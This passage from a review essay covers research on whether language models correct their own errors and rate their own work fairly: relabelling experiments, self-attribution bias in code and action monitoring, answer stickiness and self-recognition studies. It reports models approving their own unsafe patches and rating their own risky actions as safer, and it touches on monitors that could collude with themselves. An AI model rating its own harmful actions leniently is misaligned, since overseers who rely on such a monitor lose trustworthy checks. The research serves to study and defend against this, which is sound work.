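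The second claim has two more problems. In its proof, Petrova and Vejsiu derive that κ must be below the threshold, then state that κ must be above it. The threshold is also positive only when ρ is below 1, and according to the first claim there is no blind spot to remove in that case. They acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous when ρ is 1 or more, but they use a ρ of 0.95 when they check it against the success of "Wait".

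Their measurements do fit the first claim. They estimate ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models with blind spots above 60%, and at 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%. But those pairs also differ in their training, which would explain the pattern too. The main results table is harder to accept. It gives a blind spot of 64.5% without intervention, supposedly across these four models, but their individual rates average about 36%. The 64.5% exactly matches Tsui's average for 14 other models, and the 6.9% listed for "Wait" is what remains of it after a cut of 89.3%. The table therefore can't count as independent confirmation of Tsui's results.

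### Role or position

Moving an error from the assistant's turn to the user's changes its position in the conversation as well as its label. In the assistant's turn, the error is part of a reply the model is still writing, while in the user's turn it comes before the model starts its reply. Tsui points out that the design can't vary label and position separately, and therefore claims an effect of conversational role, not of authorship.

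Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to separating them. They planted a wrong step in a model's own reasoning and, leaving it there, added an exact copy under a different label, such as a user message, calculator output or stored memory. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B judged whether each reply, including its own, explicitly identified the step as wrong, and a second judge largely agreed.

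Qwen2.5-72B identified the wrong step on 16.7% of maths problems with no copy and on 70.0% with a copy in the memory block. A control copy in the same position, still labelled as the model's own reasoning, raised the rate by only 6.7 points, which could be chance, so neither position nor repetition explains most of the gain. Setting the copy apart with brackets or a neutral tag, without a new role, brought the rate to between 33% and 40%. That leaves roughly 30 points for the role label itself.

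Chen and colleagues found a significant gain for at least one label in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. However, each combination had only 30 problems, and they kept only problems on which the model had already failed to correct the step unprompted. The gains were small where the model did well without help. For example, gpt-oss-20b identified the wrong step 76.7% of the time with no copy, and DeepSeek-R1 did so every time in a small check.

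Chen and colleagues counted a correction only when the model explicitly rejected the error, whereas Tsui also counts silent recoveries. The models Chen and colleagues tested often recomputed the right answer without mentioning the wrong step, and when they scored final answers instead, relabelling made no significant difference. Explicit rejection is the more relevant outcome for a user who has disputed a claim, since a model can give a correct answer without admitting that its earlier one was wrong.

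General warnings did little to help. Telling Qwen2.5-72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate from 16.7% to 3.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model can check a claim but has trouble treating a line of its own reasoning as something separate that it can reject. They also argue that "Wait" is incidental, because putting it before the copied claim in a user message usually added no benefit. This is consistent with Tsui's result, because Tsui put the word in the assistant's turn, where no role change could explain its effect.

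### Planted errors and real ones

In both experiments, the error is labelled as the model's own, but the model didn't make it and may be able to tell. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models process their own answers and one another's, all placed in the assistant's turn. Every model predicted the next token more confidently when the text was its own. The effect was near zero in the smallest models they tested and largest in those with around 70 billion parameters. They also found that models could report, when asked, that someone had prefilled their reply.

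A large model may therefore read an error planted in its own turn as someone else's text. If that makes the model less committed to the error, the benchmark would understate how firmly models stick to mistakes they really made. But a model may also be unable to correct its real mistakes, whoever's turn they appear in. Tsui's models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of theirs in a user's turn, which isn't enough to tell which effect is larger. Tsui accordingly describes the 64.5% as a property of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

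## Does a model rate its work more leniently in the conversation that produced it?

A model may respond differently to a planted error than to one it made itself. A tester can check this by giving the same model text that it wrote and text that it didn't, and comparing how it treats them. Khullar and colleagues did this, but they asked models to rate the text, whereas Tsui had counted corrections. Two of the four researchers on Khullar's team work at Anthropic, and the other two were at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research.

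Khullar and colleagues use the term self-attribution bias for a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct, or less risky, when the conversation's format implies that the model took it. This differs from self-preference, where a judge may favour its own text simply because it is better written. They compare ratings of the same text in different formats, so a difference in quality can't explain the bias.

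### Three formats

For code, the three formats worked like this:

1. In the same-turn format, the user asks for a patch and a rating of it in one message, and the model gives both in one reply.
2. In the previous-turn format, the patch is in an assistant message, and a new user message asks the model to rate "the above patch".
3. In the fresh format, which serves as the baseline, a user message in a new conversation contains the patch, describes it only as "a proposed code patch" and asks for a rating.

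Khullar and colleagues varied who wrote the text separately from its format, so a patch by one model can appear in another model's assistant turn. A rating is on-policy when the judge wrote the text and off-policy when another model or a person did.

The previous-turn format only imitates a real conversation, because the testers record the patch beforehand and paste it into the assistant's message without any hidden reasoning that led to it. It is also unclear exactly how the same-turn format worked. Khullar and colleagues describe a model that writes and rates a patch in one reply, but they say in their limitations that the patches came from a model that had not also been asked for a rating. They expect this to make the bias look smaller than it would be in use.

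They report results for ten models but list eleven: three Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-5 and two open models from OpenAI. The newest were released in August 2025.

### Telling good patches from bad ones

The clearest result comes from code, because tests can check whether the answer is correct. Khullar and colleagues took issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, and kept those that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve, so that many patches would be plausible but wrong. The model being tested wrote one patch for each issue, and the benchmark's tests determined whether it worked.

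To measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones, they used the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(r_pass > r_fail) + ½ P(r_pass = r_fail)

A judge that always rates passing patches above failing ones has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. When models rated their own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in the fresh format, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The ratings would therefore put a random pair of one passing and one failing patch in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a fresh context and 11% of the time in the turn that produced them.

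The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it would have stayed at 0.99 if the model had added two points to every patch in its own turn. The drop means that some patches gained more than others, and Khullar and colleagues found that the failing ones gained the most. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since a patch that already scores 9 out of 10 has little room to rise. Whatever the cause, a tool that approves every patch above a fixed rating will let through more bad ones.

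An AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a model judging its own code without running it. The verdicts that Tanveer's Gemini reviewer gave on its own answers work out to an AUROC of about 0.75, though the tasks are very different, so both figures could be right. A commenter on Khullar and colleagues' LessWrong post about the study raised a related worry. In the study's charts, average ratings hardly differed between the models that wrote the patches, and most judges seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than those of its smallest version, GPT-5 nano. The commenter wondered whether the task was easy or the judges' ratings carried little information, but thought the main finding stood regardless. That seems right, because the bias concerns how ratings change between formats.

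### Crossing the format with the author

The two formats also differ in wording, which could explain why ratings are lower in a fresh context. For example, "a proposed code patch" may make the model more critical than "your patch" does. Khullar and colleagues tried several versions of the fresh prompt, including requests to judge objectively or fairly, and the ratings changed little.

Varying the author is a better check. If the fresh prompt made every judge take a point off every patch, the gap between the formats would be one point whoever wrote the patch. Khullar and colleagues calculated the gap for each pair of judge and author and found that it was concentrated where a model judged its own patch. With another model's patch, the gap was usually smaller and often vanished. The AUROC for another model's patches was 0.99 in both the same-turn and the previous-turn format.

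A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of patches may therefore get 0.99 and then see worse performance when the monitor rates its own work. The result also supports the suspicion that tests with planted errors, such as Tsui's and Song's, understate how firmly a model stands by its own mistakes. The inference isn't conclusive, because rating a patch and correcting an error are different tasks.

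Khullar and colleagues describe this comparison inconsistently. In the main text, Claude Sonnet 4 is always the judge, and only the author of the patches changes. According to a figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own code in one case and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the other, so the judge changed and the code did not. If the caption is right, the 0.99 for another model's patches may partly reflect a better judge. According to an appendix, they also told the judge in the cross-model experiments that another model had written the text, which would change the label along with the author. None of this affects the drop from 0.99 to 0.89, where the same judge rates its own patches in both formats. The claim that the bias is specific to a model's own work depends more on the charts covering many pairs of models, which mostly support it.

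Another LessWrong reader wondered how much of the effect comes from having the text in the context twice, and how much from the process that produced the first copy. Repetition is an unlikely cause, because the patch appears only once in the published prompts for code, and repeating a text should affect other models' patches too. The process may contribute, but the bias also appears without it, when testers paste a finished patch into an earlier turn.

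The comments also discuss whether models favour their own patches even in a fresh context, which matters more for fresh-context re-asking. A reader pointed out that comparing the ratings isn't enough, since some models write better patches than others. To cancel this out, the reader suggested averaging the ratings two models give each other's work and comparing that with the average of the ratings they give their own. Khullar replied with a chart of the ratings for each pair, in which models were hardly more lenient towards their own patches in the fresh format. This is encouraging for using a model to check its own work in a new conversation, although it applies only to these coding tasks, and the judges may have had trouble telling any of the patches apart.

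### Where more reasoning didn't help, and where the bias was weaker

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating how harmful some code was, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Longer reasoning sometimes weakened it, which they suggest is because the conversation then differs more from the one in which the model wrote the code. In Tsui's experiments, however, reasoning largely closed the gap between how well models handled errors in their own turn and errors in the user's. Both results can be true, because a model can reach the right answer by solving the problem again without rating its first attempt any lower.

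The study found the same leniency when models rated the security of code they had written or the risk of actions they had taken on a computer. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation implied that the patch was its own. Occasionally a model rated an action's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the action appeared as its own. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, found that models forced to take one harmful action rated it 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

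Models are lenient mainly towards their own work, but there are exceptions. In one dataset, models rated risky computer actions as less risky when the actions appeared in the assistant's turn, even though the models had not produced them. In another test, models judged how harmful open-ended texts were, again without having written them. Three of the ten models were more lenient when the text was in their own turn, with the largest shift, 0.74 points out of 10, from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The other seven were stricter, with the largest shift, 2.42 points, from Gemma 3 27B. Khullar and colleagues describe lenient shifts as more common than strict ones in judgements of this kind, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

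They also used multiple-choice questions to separate a model's preference for its own choice from a general tendency to favour any option that appears in its turn. The model rated every option, chose one, and then rated them all again. It raised its ratings for the option it had chosen. If any option placed in its turn had gained as much, the placement would have been the cause.

Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks and prompts are simple. They did not study long conversations or conversations condensed to save space, and they had few examples of models taking seriously harmful actions of their own accord, so it is unclear how large the bias would be for a programming assistant that has been working for hours.

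A monitor that approves its own bad actions could appear to be colluding with itself, which is one thing researchers worry about with models that secretly pursue their own goals. Khullar and colleagues think this is a very unlikely explanation for the leniency of the models they tested. The leniency goes away if someone moves the action and its history into a new context and asks there.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

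A patch is a long text, and a model might rate it well or badly for many reasons. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied much simpler outputs, single-letter answers, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*.

Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. After the model had answered, a second prompt gave it another model's answer and accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers had invented this other model, and its answer agreed with Gemma's, contradicted it or was left blank. Gemma could then keep its answer or change it.

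Gemma's first answer was visible in its earlier turn in half the conditions. In the other half, "xx" replaced it, so the model had to choose again without seeing its first choice. The researchers knew the first answer in both cases, and they measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two letters. The table shows how often the second answer differed from the first, including in the variations described below.

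| Experiment | Changed, first answer hidden | Changed, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, all advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, contrary advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| o1-preview, harder questions | 42.6% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, invented cities | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, first answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Some changes with the answer hidden are due to chance, since the software sampled answers according to their probabilities. But when Gemma could see its first answer and the advice was blank, it never changed its answer. GPT-4o changed its answer 0.7% of the time, compared with 35.2% when the answer was hidden. Across all conditions, seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 points on a 100-point scale, though the answer contained no new information. With the answer hidden and the advice blank, Gemma's confidence was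 almost exactly right.

Kumaran and colleagues then tested simpler explanations, including that Gemma copied the earlier letter without rereading the question. They gave it a task that it always gets right, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its real answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was not just copying. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, though the made-up advice may account for some of those cases.

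Another explanation was that a model gives more weight to anything in its context than to what it learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that everything Gemma needed was in its context. Gemma still changed its answer about half as often when its first answer was visible as when it was hidden.

Finally, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. They conclude that the bias comes from a drive for consistency with the model's own earlier answer, not from a tendency to stick to any answer it sees. That conclusion needs some care, because they also told Gemma in the new prompt that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which might be a reason to discount the answer regardless of its source.

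The result also seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that stating who wrote a patch has little effect on its rating. They varied the statement while the patch was in a user's turn. In the experiment with Gemma, the answer apparently stayed in the model's own turn, with a statement that the model hadn't written it. It may be that such a statement can stop a model from treating text in its own turn as its own work, but can't make it treat text in a user's turn that way. Neither group tested this.

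Gemma also gave too much weight to contradiction. Suppose it is 80% confident in an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

or by about 17 points. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as this kind of calculation would justify. The factor was still 2.0 when the answer was visible, after the researchers had corrected for the boost from seeing it. When advice agreed with Gemma, it updated by about the right amount.

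When a user disputes a model's answer, having already given that answer makes the model overconfident in it, while the user's objection makes the model too likely to retract it. Whether the model defends or retracts the answer depends partly on which effect is stronger, so neither response is good evidence of what it would conclude without these effects.

Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed both effects. For o1-preview, Kumaran and colleagues could confirm only that it stuck to visible answers, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to measure its confidence. They couldn't analyse a small DeepSeek model properly because it did not follow advice sensibly. All the questions had fixed options, and the models gave no reasons for their answers, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly a model sticks to a claim after arguing for it over several paragraphs.

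### How far the human comparison goes

Both groups compare their findings with choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to think better of an option after choosing it. Kumaran and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon, in which participants made a two-way choice about the direction of a field of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards the choice they had made. One explanation is that people stop tracking the alternatives once they commit to a choice, which saves effort and keeps their later actions consistent. According to other accounts, people play up what they chose to avoid regret.

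Models behave like people here, but the explanations for people's behaviour may not apply to models. Neither study shows that a model saves any effort by sticking to its answer or has any regret to avoid. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that brains and language models share a basic strategy of staying consistent even when it makes them less accurate, but their experiments measure only the behaviour. A simpler possibility, which neither study tested, is that people in the training text usually stand by what they have said, and the model continues the pattern. A LessWrong reader suggested much the same about the ratings of code, describing the bias as a successful simulation of a human frailty.

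People and models also differ in memory. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people can't simply un-know something that might bias them, even when they have an incentive to pretend they don't know it. They have to guess how biased they are and adjust for it. With a model, a tester can delete the message from its context. This let Kumaran and colleagues measure Gemma's confidence in its first answer and then have it choose again without any trace of that answer, which they note would be impossible with human participants.

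## Can a model recognise its own text when no author is named?

Pasting a claim into a fresh context without naming its author still shows the model the original wording. If the model can recognise that wording as its own, the test isn't blind, and the model may be as lenient as it is when the claim appears in its own turn. Otherwise, leaving out the name removes the influence of authorship.

A model might be unable to tell who wrote a text and still rate it highly because the style is familiar. Leaving out the author's name wouldn't help in that case.

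### Recognition and preference in news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) started most of this work with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They use "self" in an empirical sense, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself, so by their definitions a model can prefer its own text without recognising it.

The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that include human summaries, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each XSUM summary is a single sentence, and each CNN/DailyMail summary is three or four short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised the same articles, and the researchers standardised punctuation and capital letters so that these wouldn't reveal the author.

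Each model then took two kinds of test. In the pairwise test, it saw an article with two summaries, one of them its own, and had to pick the one it had written or, in a separate prompt, the one it preferred. In the individual test, it saw one summary and either answered whether it had written that summary or rated it from 1 to 5. The scores come from the probabilities the model gave to each reply, and 0.5 is chance. The researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time when the order changed, and GPT-4 did so 25% of the time.

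GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and humans with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored between 48% and 54%, close to chance. All three models found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own.

The individual test is closer to re-asking, where the model usually sees one text with nothing to compare it to. Only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance on this test. On the one-sentence summaries, it scored 0.71 against human authors but only 0.53 against GPT-3.5. It also rarely identified any summary as its own, even when it had written it, whereas the two weaker models did so too often.

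GPT-4 strongly preferred its own summaries in the pairwise test, at 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. The study had no independent measure of quality, so some of this preference may have been deserved. But Panickssery and colleagues point out that when two models compare the same pair of summaries, their preferences for their own add up to more than 1, so on some articles each model prefers its own summary and at least one of them must be wrong.

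### Training recognition up and down

To find out whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers changed how well the models recognised themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, with the model's own summary as the correct choice, and tested them on the other 500. They also fine-tuned them on tasks unrelated to authorship, such as picking the longer summary. These are GPT-3.5's scores on CNN/DailyMail after training on the same collection:

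| Training task | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick its own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Always answer "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The researchers found a linear trend across models and datasets, in which stronger recognition went with stronger preference for the model's own text. The effect of training on one dataset carried over to the other. GPT-3.5's recognition on XSUM rose from 0.54 to 0.76 after training on CNN/DailyMail, and its preference rose from 0.58 to 0.79. The results for Llama 2 are less clear, because the paper's text reports accuracy above 90% for both models after training, but its tables give Llama 2 recognition scores between 0.45 and 0.79.

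Panickssery and colleagues included the unrelated tasks to rule out confounders. Fine-tuning of any kind might change a model's preferences, or a property such as length might affect both scores. The models trained on these tasks fell on the same line as the others, which the researchers took as a sign that fine-tuning had not introduced a confounder.

A model that couldn't tell which summary was its own would score 0.5, however, and the model trained on length scored 0.17. It usually chose the other summary as its own, presumably because it had learned to pick the longer one, and it chose the same summary when asked which it preferred. The simplest explanation is that training taught it one rule for choosing between "1" and "2", which it applied to both questions. That would produce the same straight-line relationship between recognition and preference without recognition causing preference.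 So the controls don't rule out a shared cause, and may even be an example of one.

The researchers acknowledge that their evidence supports the causal claim but doesn't fully validate it. They also argue that if a model recognises its own text by its wordiness, length is part of how recognition works and not a confounder. They checked one alternative explanation, that training had simply improved the models' writing. It probably hadn't, because judges slightly preferred the summaries the models wrote before training.

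### Familiar text instead of own text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, explain the preference without recognition. They propose that judges favour text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that text. A model writes by drawing tokens to which it gives high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it.

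They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, and had eight models judge the same pairs. They measured bias as how often a judge agreed with the human when the human preferred the judge's own answer, minus how often it agreed when the human preferred the other answer. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time when the human preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when the human preferred the other, a bias of 0.52. Two of the open models also had a significant bias, and three had a slightly negative one.

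To test the perplexity explanation, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Four of the six open models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than humans did. At a given difference in perplexity, these models were about as likely to choose an answer when it was their own as when it came from another model. If recognising their own text had an effect of its own, they should have chosen their own answers more often.

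The main weakness is that the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had by far the largest bias. They added newer Llama models, which also favoured predictable text, but the collection contained no answers by those models, so any preference for their own text couldn't be measured. One of the four open models, oasst-pythia-12b, also doesn't fit the explanation very well. It favoured predictable text, and its own answers were more predictable to it than other models' answers, yet its measured bias was slightly negative.

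Perplexity also explains only part of what judges prefer in other settings. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied a judge that compares answers in different languages, and found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between its preferences and the difference in log perplexity, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more inclined to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese. This was a study of language bias, so it doesn't show what else might drive self-preference.

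The two explanations are hard to tell apart with an ordinary paraphrase. If another model rewords a claim before the tester pastes it in, the judge's leniency should shrink under either one. Rewording removes the clues to authorship that recognition depends on, and it also makes the text less predictable, and so less familiar, to the judge.

Text from a sibling model, such as a smaller version from the same developer, would be a better test. A judge that relies on recognition should favour its sibling's text only when it misidentifies it as its own, whereas a judge that relies on familiarity should favour the text to the extent that it finds it predictable, even when it correctly answers that it didn't write it. If familiarity is the cause, having a sibling model review a claim removes less of the bias than it seems to.

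### Rewording the answer

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, ran the paraphrase experiment that Feng and the other researchers on the 2024 study had suggested. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages, so they could tell which answers were right. Each model chose an option and gave its reason. The judge then compared its own answer with another model's, in both orders, and the researchers dropped the cases where its choice changed with the order.

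When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, the more capable judges did worst relative to their overall accuracy. In these cases, judges were also more likely to prefer an answer that they identified as their own (r = 0.63). Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, later reran both this set-up and the 2024 summaries and attributed most of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on questions they had got wrong. The next section discusses this explanation.

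Mahbub and Feng had an outside model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The change was small enough that human raters saw no difference in quality, but it made judges more willing to reject their own wrong answers. These are the results for four judges they added as a check, with accuracy measured only on cases where the judge was wrong:

| Judge | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, two synonyms | Recognition, original | Recognition, two synonyms |
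|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The effects are real but modest, and three of the judges still chose their own wrong answer about two times in three. Mistral gained the most in accuracy although it hardly ever recognised its own answers even before the edits, which is odd if lower recognition caused the gain. The judges' verdicts changed much less when the same edits appeared in answers by two other models, so the synonyms probably didn't just make the answers worse. Over all the questions, including those where a judge was right to prefer itself, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for the other three, with the largest drop for DeepSeek-V3.

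Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. Self-preference and recognition both rose, although this more thorough change should have reduced self-preference further. They conclude that the judge, with no difference in style to guide it, picked the answer it agreed with.

This result doesn't settle whether a simple perplexity account is right, because the experiment didn't measure perplexity. The result seems to count against that account, since the judge had just put the rival answer into its own words. But the content of an answer affects its perplexity too. A model that judges B to be the right option will probably assign a high perplexity to an argument for C, however it is worded.

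The increase is less worrying for re-asking than for impartial judging. Re-asking is meant to reveal what the model concludes about a claim, so a model that endorses a claim because it still agrees with it has given a useful answer. The tester only needs to remove the effect of style, so an outside model should reword the judge's own claim, which is the opposite of the second experiment. Mahbub and Feng did something similar with code, using an outside model to restyle the judge's programs without changing what the programs did. Accuracy rose or stayed the same against every rival for both Llama judges, though the percentages suggest that some comparisons used a few dozen problems or fewer.

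### Where recognition fails

Other researchers have found much less evidence that models can recognise their own text. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had ten models write and answer security questions, meaning questions whose answers should help a model to identify itself. After removing answers that named a model or company, they asked each model to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The table shows how often each model did so when answers were limited to 100 words, where chance is 50%. A preamble is an opening such as a compliment to the user, and a refusal is a remark that an AI can't do what the question asks.

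| Model | No preamble or refusal | Preamble | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 80% | 88% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62% | 82% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 65% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52% | 57% | 54% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52% | 62% | 49% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51% | 60% | 62% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 45% | 49% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | 41% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 37% | 42% |
| Command R+ | 37% | 36% | 39% |

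Without those giveaways, Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo were at chance, and only Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus were well above it. The four lowest-scoring models did worse than chance, so something must have steered them towards other models' answers. Davidson and colleagues think models pick the answer they consider best. Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. When the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written, the pattern was much the same.

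This is another possible explanation for the 2024 summary results. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models. If it usually wrote the better summary, it could appear to recognise its own work by picking the better one when asked which it wrote. Recognition and preference would then be correlated because the model answers both questions by picking the better summary.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that length also helped a model recognise its own text. (This is Nina Panickssery; Arjun Panickssery led the summaries study.) The chat version of Llama 3 8B seemed good at telling its text from that of other models, but its texts were often longer. When they trimmed the texts to the same length, most of this ability disappeared. The model could still tell its own text from human writing. With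 a single text to judge, it was right 57% to 66% of the time on three datasets and at chance on the fourth.

The base model, which had no chat training, was at chance on all four. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model learned during post-training what its own output looks like. They also checked whether the chat model was using perplexity and found correlations of 0.16 at most, usually in the wrong direction. It would mostly have done better by relying on perplexity alone. This is evidence that the model doesn't recognise its own text by perplexity, but a judge could still prefer low-perplexity text without using perplexity to identify the author.

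They then found a direction in the model's activations associated with claims of authorship. Adding it made the model claim every text in one test, including human-written ones, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. So something inside the chat model controls whether it claims a text, but this doesn't show that the same thing makes its ratings more generous.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent of these studies and covers the strongest models. It tested ten, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, on 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500. Each model had written a tenth of the texts. When asked to name the author from a list of all ten, the models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and chance is 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses were GPT or Claude models, which had written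 40% of those texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves.

Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written a given text. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never said a text was theirs. GLM-4.5 said nearly half of them were, and when asked who it was, it identified itself as Claude half the time. In their reasoning, the models often linked good writing to GPT and Claude, much as Davidson's models picked the best answer.

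A model that denies writing a text may still be able to recognise it as its own, however. In one case GPT-5 reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship unless it was certain, and Bai and colleagues say developers may have trained commercial models not to recognise themselves. G. and Lindsey found that models predict the next token more confidently when the preceding text is their own, so a model can process its own text differently without being able to name the author. The models in these studies also have successors, which may do better.

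### Short claims and long passages

None of these experiments measures recognition of a disputed claim in a fresh context, but they suggest that the amount of text the tester pastes in matters. A one-line claim gives a model little to recognise, because anyone saying that 13 is a factor of 9677 would write much the same sentence. A one-sentence summary leaves the author more choices. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from human ones, but when shown one summary at a time, it was only slightly better than chance at telling its own from GPT-3.5's.

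A long passage gives a model more signs of its own writing, such as openings, formatting, favourite phrases and the way an argument is ordered. If the model finds its own writing slightly more predictable at each token, those small differences also add up over several hundred tokens. In *Know Thyself?*, accuracy fell as the texts got longer, which seems to contradict this, but part of the change was in how readily models claimed a text. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered "no" to short texts and "yes" to long ones, whoever had written them. This tells us little about whether a text's style affects the rating a model gives it.

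A tester should reduce the dispute to one sentence if possible. If the model needs the whole passage to find the error, the tester can cut the preamble and have an unrelated model reword the rest, then check that the error is still there, because the other model may have fixed it. Asking about both versions is also useful. If the model accepts the passage in its own words but rejects an accurate paraphrase, the wording was probably affecting its verdict.

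## How much self-preference remains once quality and difficulty are controlled?

Rewording a claim before asking again guards against leniency caused by its wording. But a judge model can vote for its own text for reasons unrelated to who wrote it, and early measurements of self-preference counted many of those votes as bias.

A model can often choose its own answers without being biased towards them. If a strong model prefers its own answers to a weak model's on 80 questions out of 100, its answers may have been better on those 80. Difficult questions can also make a model look biased. A model that got a question wrong often knows too little to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so when it chooses between its own wrong answer and another model's right one, it picks its own about half the time. It would have picked anyone else's wrong answer just as often.

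### Tasks with right answers

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, controlled for quality by using tasks that a program can mark: maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions about facts (MMLU) and short programming exercises (MBPP+). (A different Chen led the experiments that relabelled reasoning steps.) Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families acted as judges. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The judge saw every pair in both orders, without the models' names, and could call a tie.

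To separate deserved votes from undeserved ones, they used only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right, and calculated two rates:

- The legitimate self-preference ratio is the share of a judge's votes for itself that went to a correct answer.
- The harmful self-preference propensity is how often a judge still votes for itself when its answer is wrong and the other model's is right.

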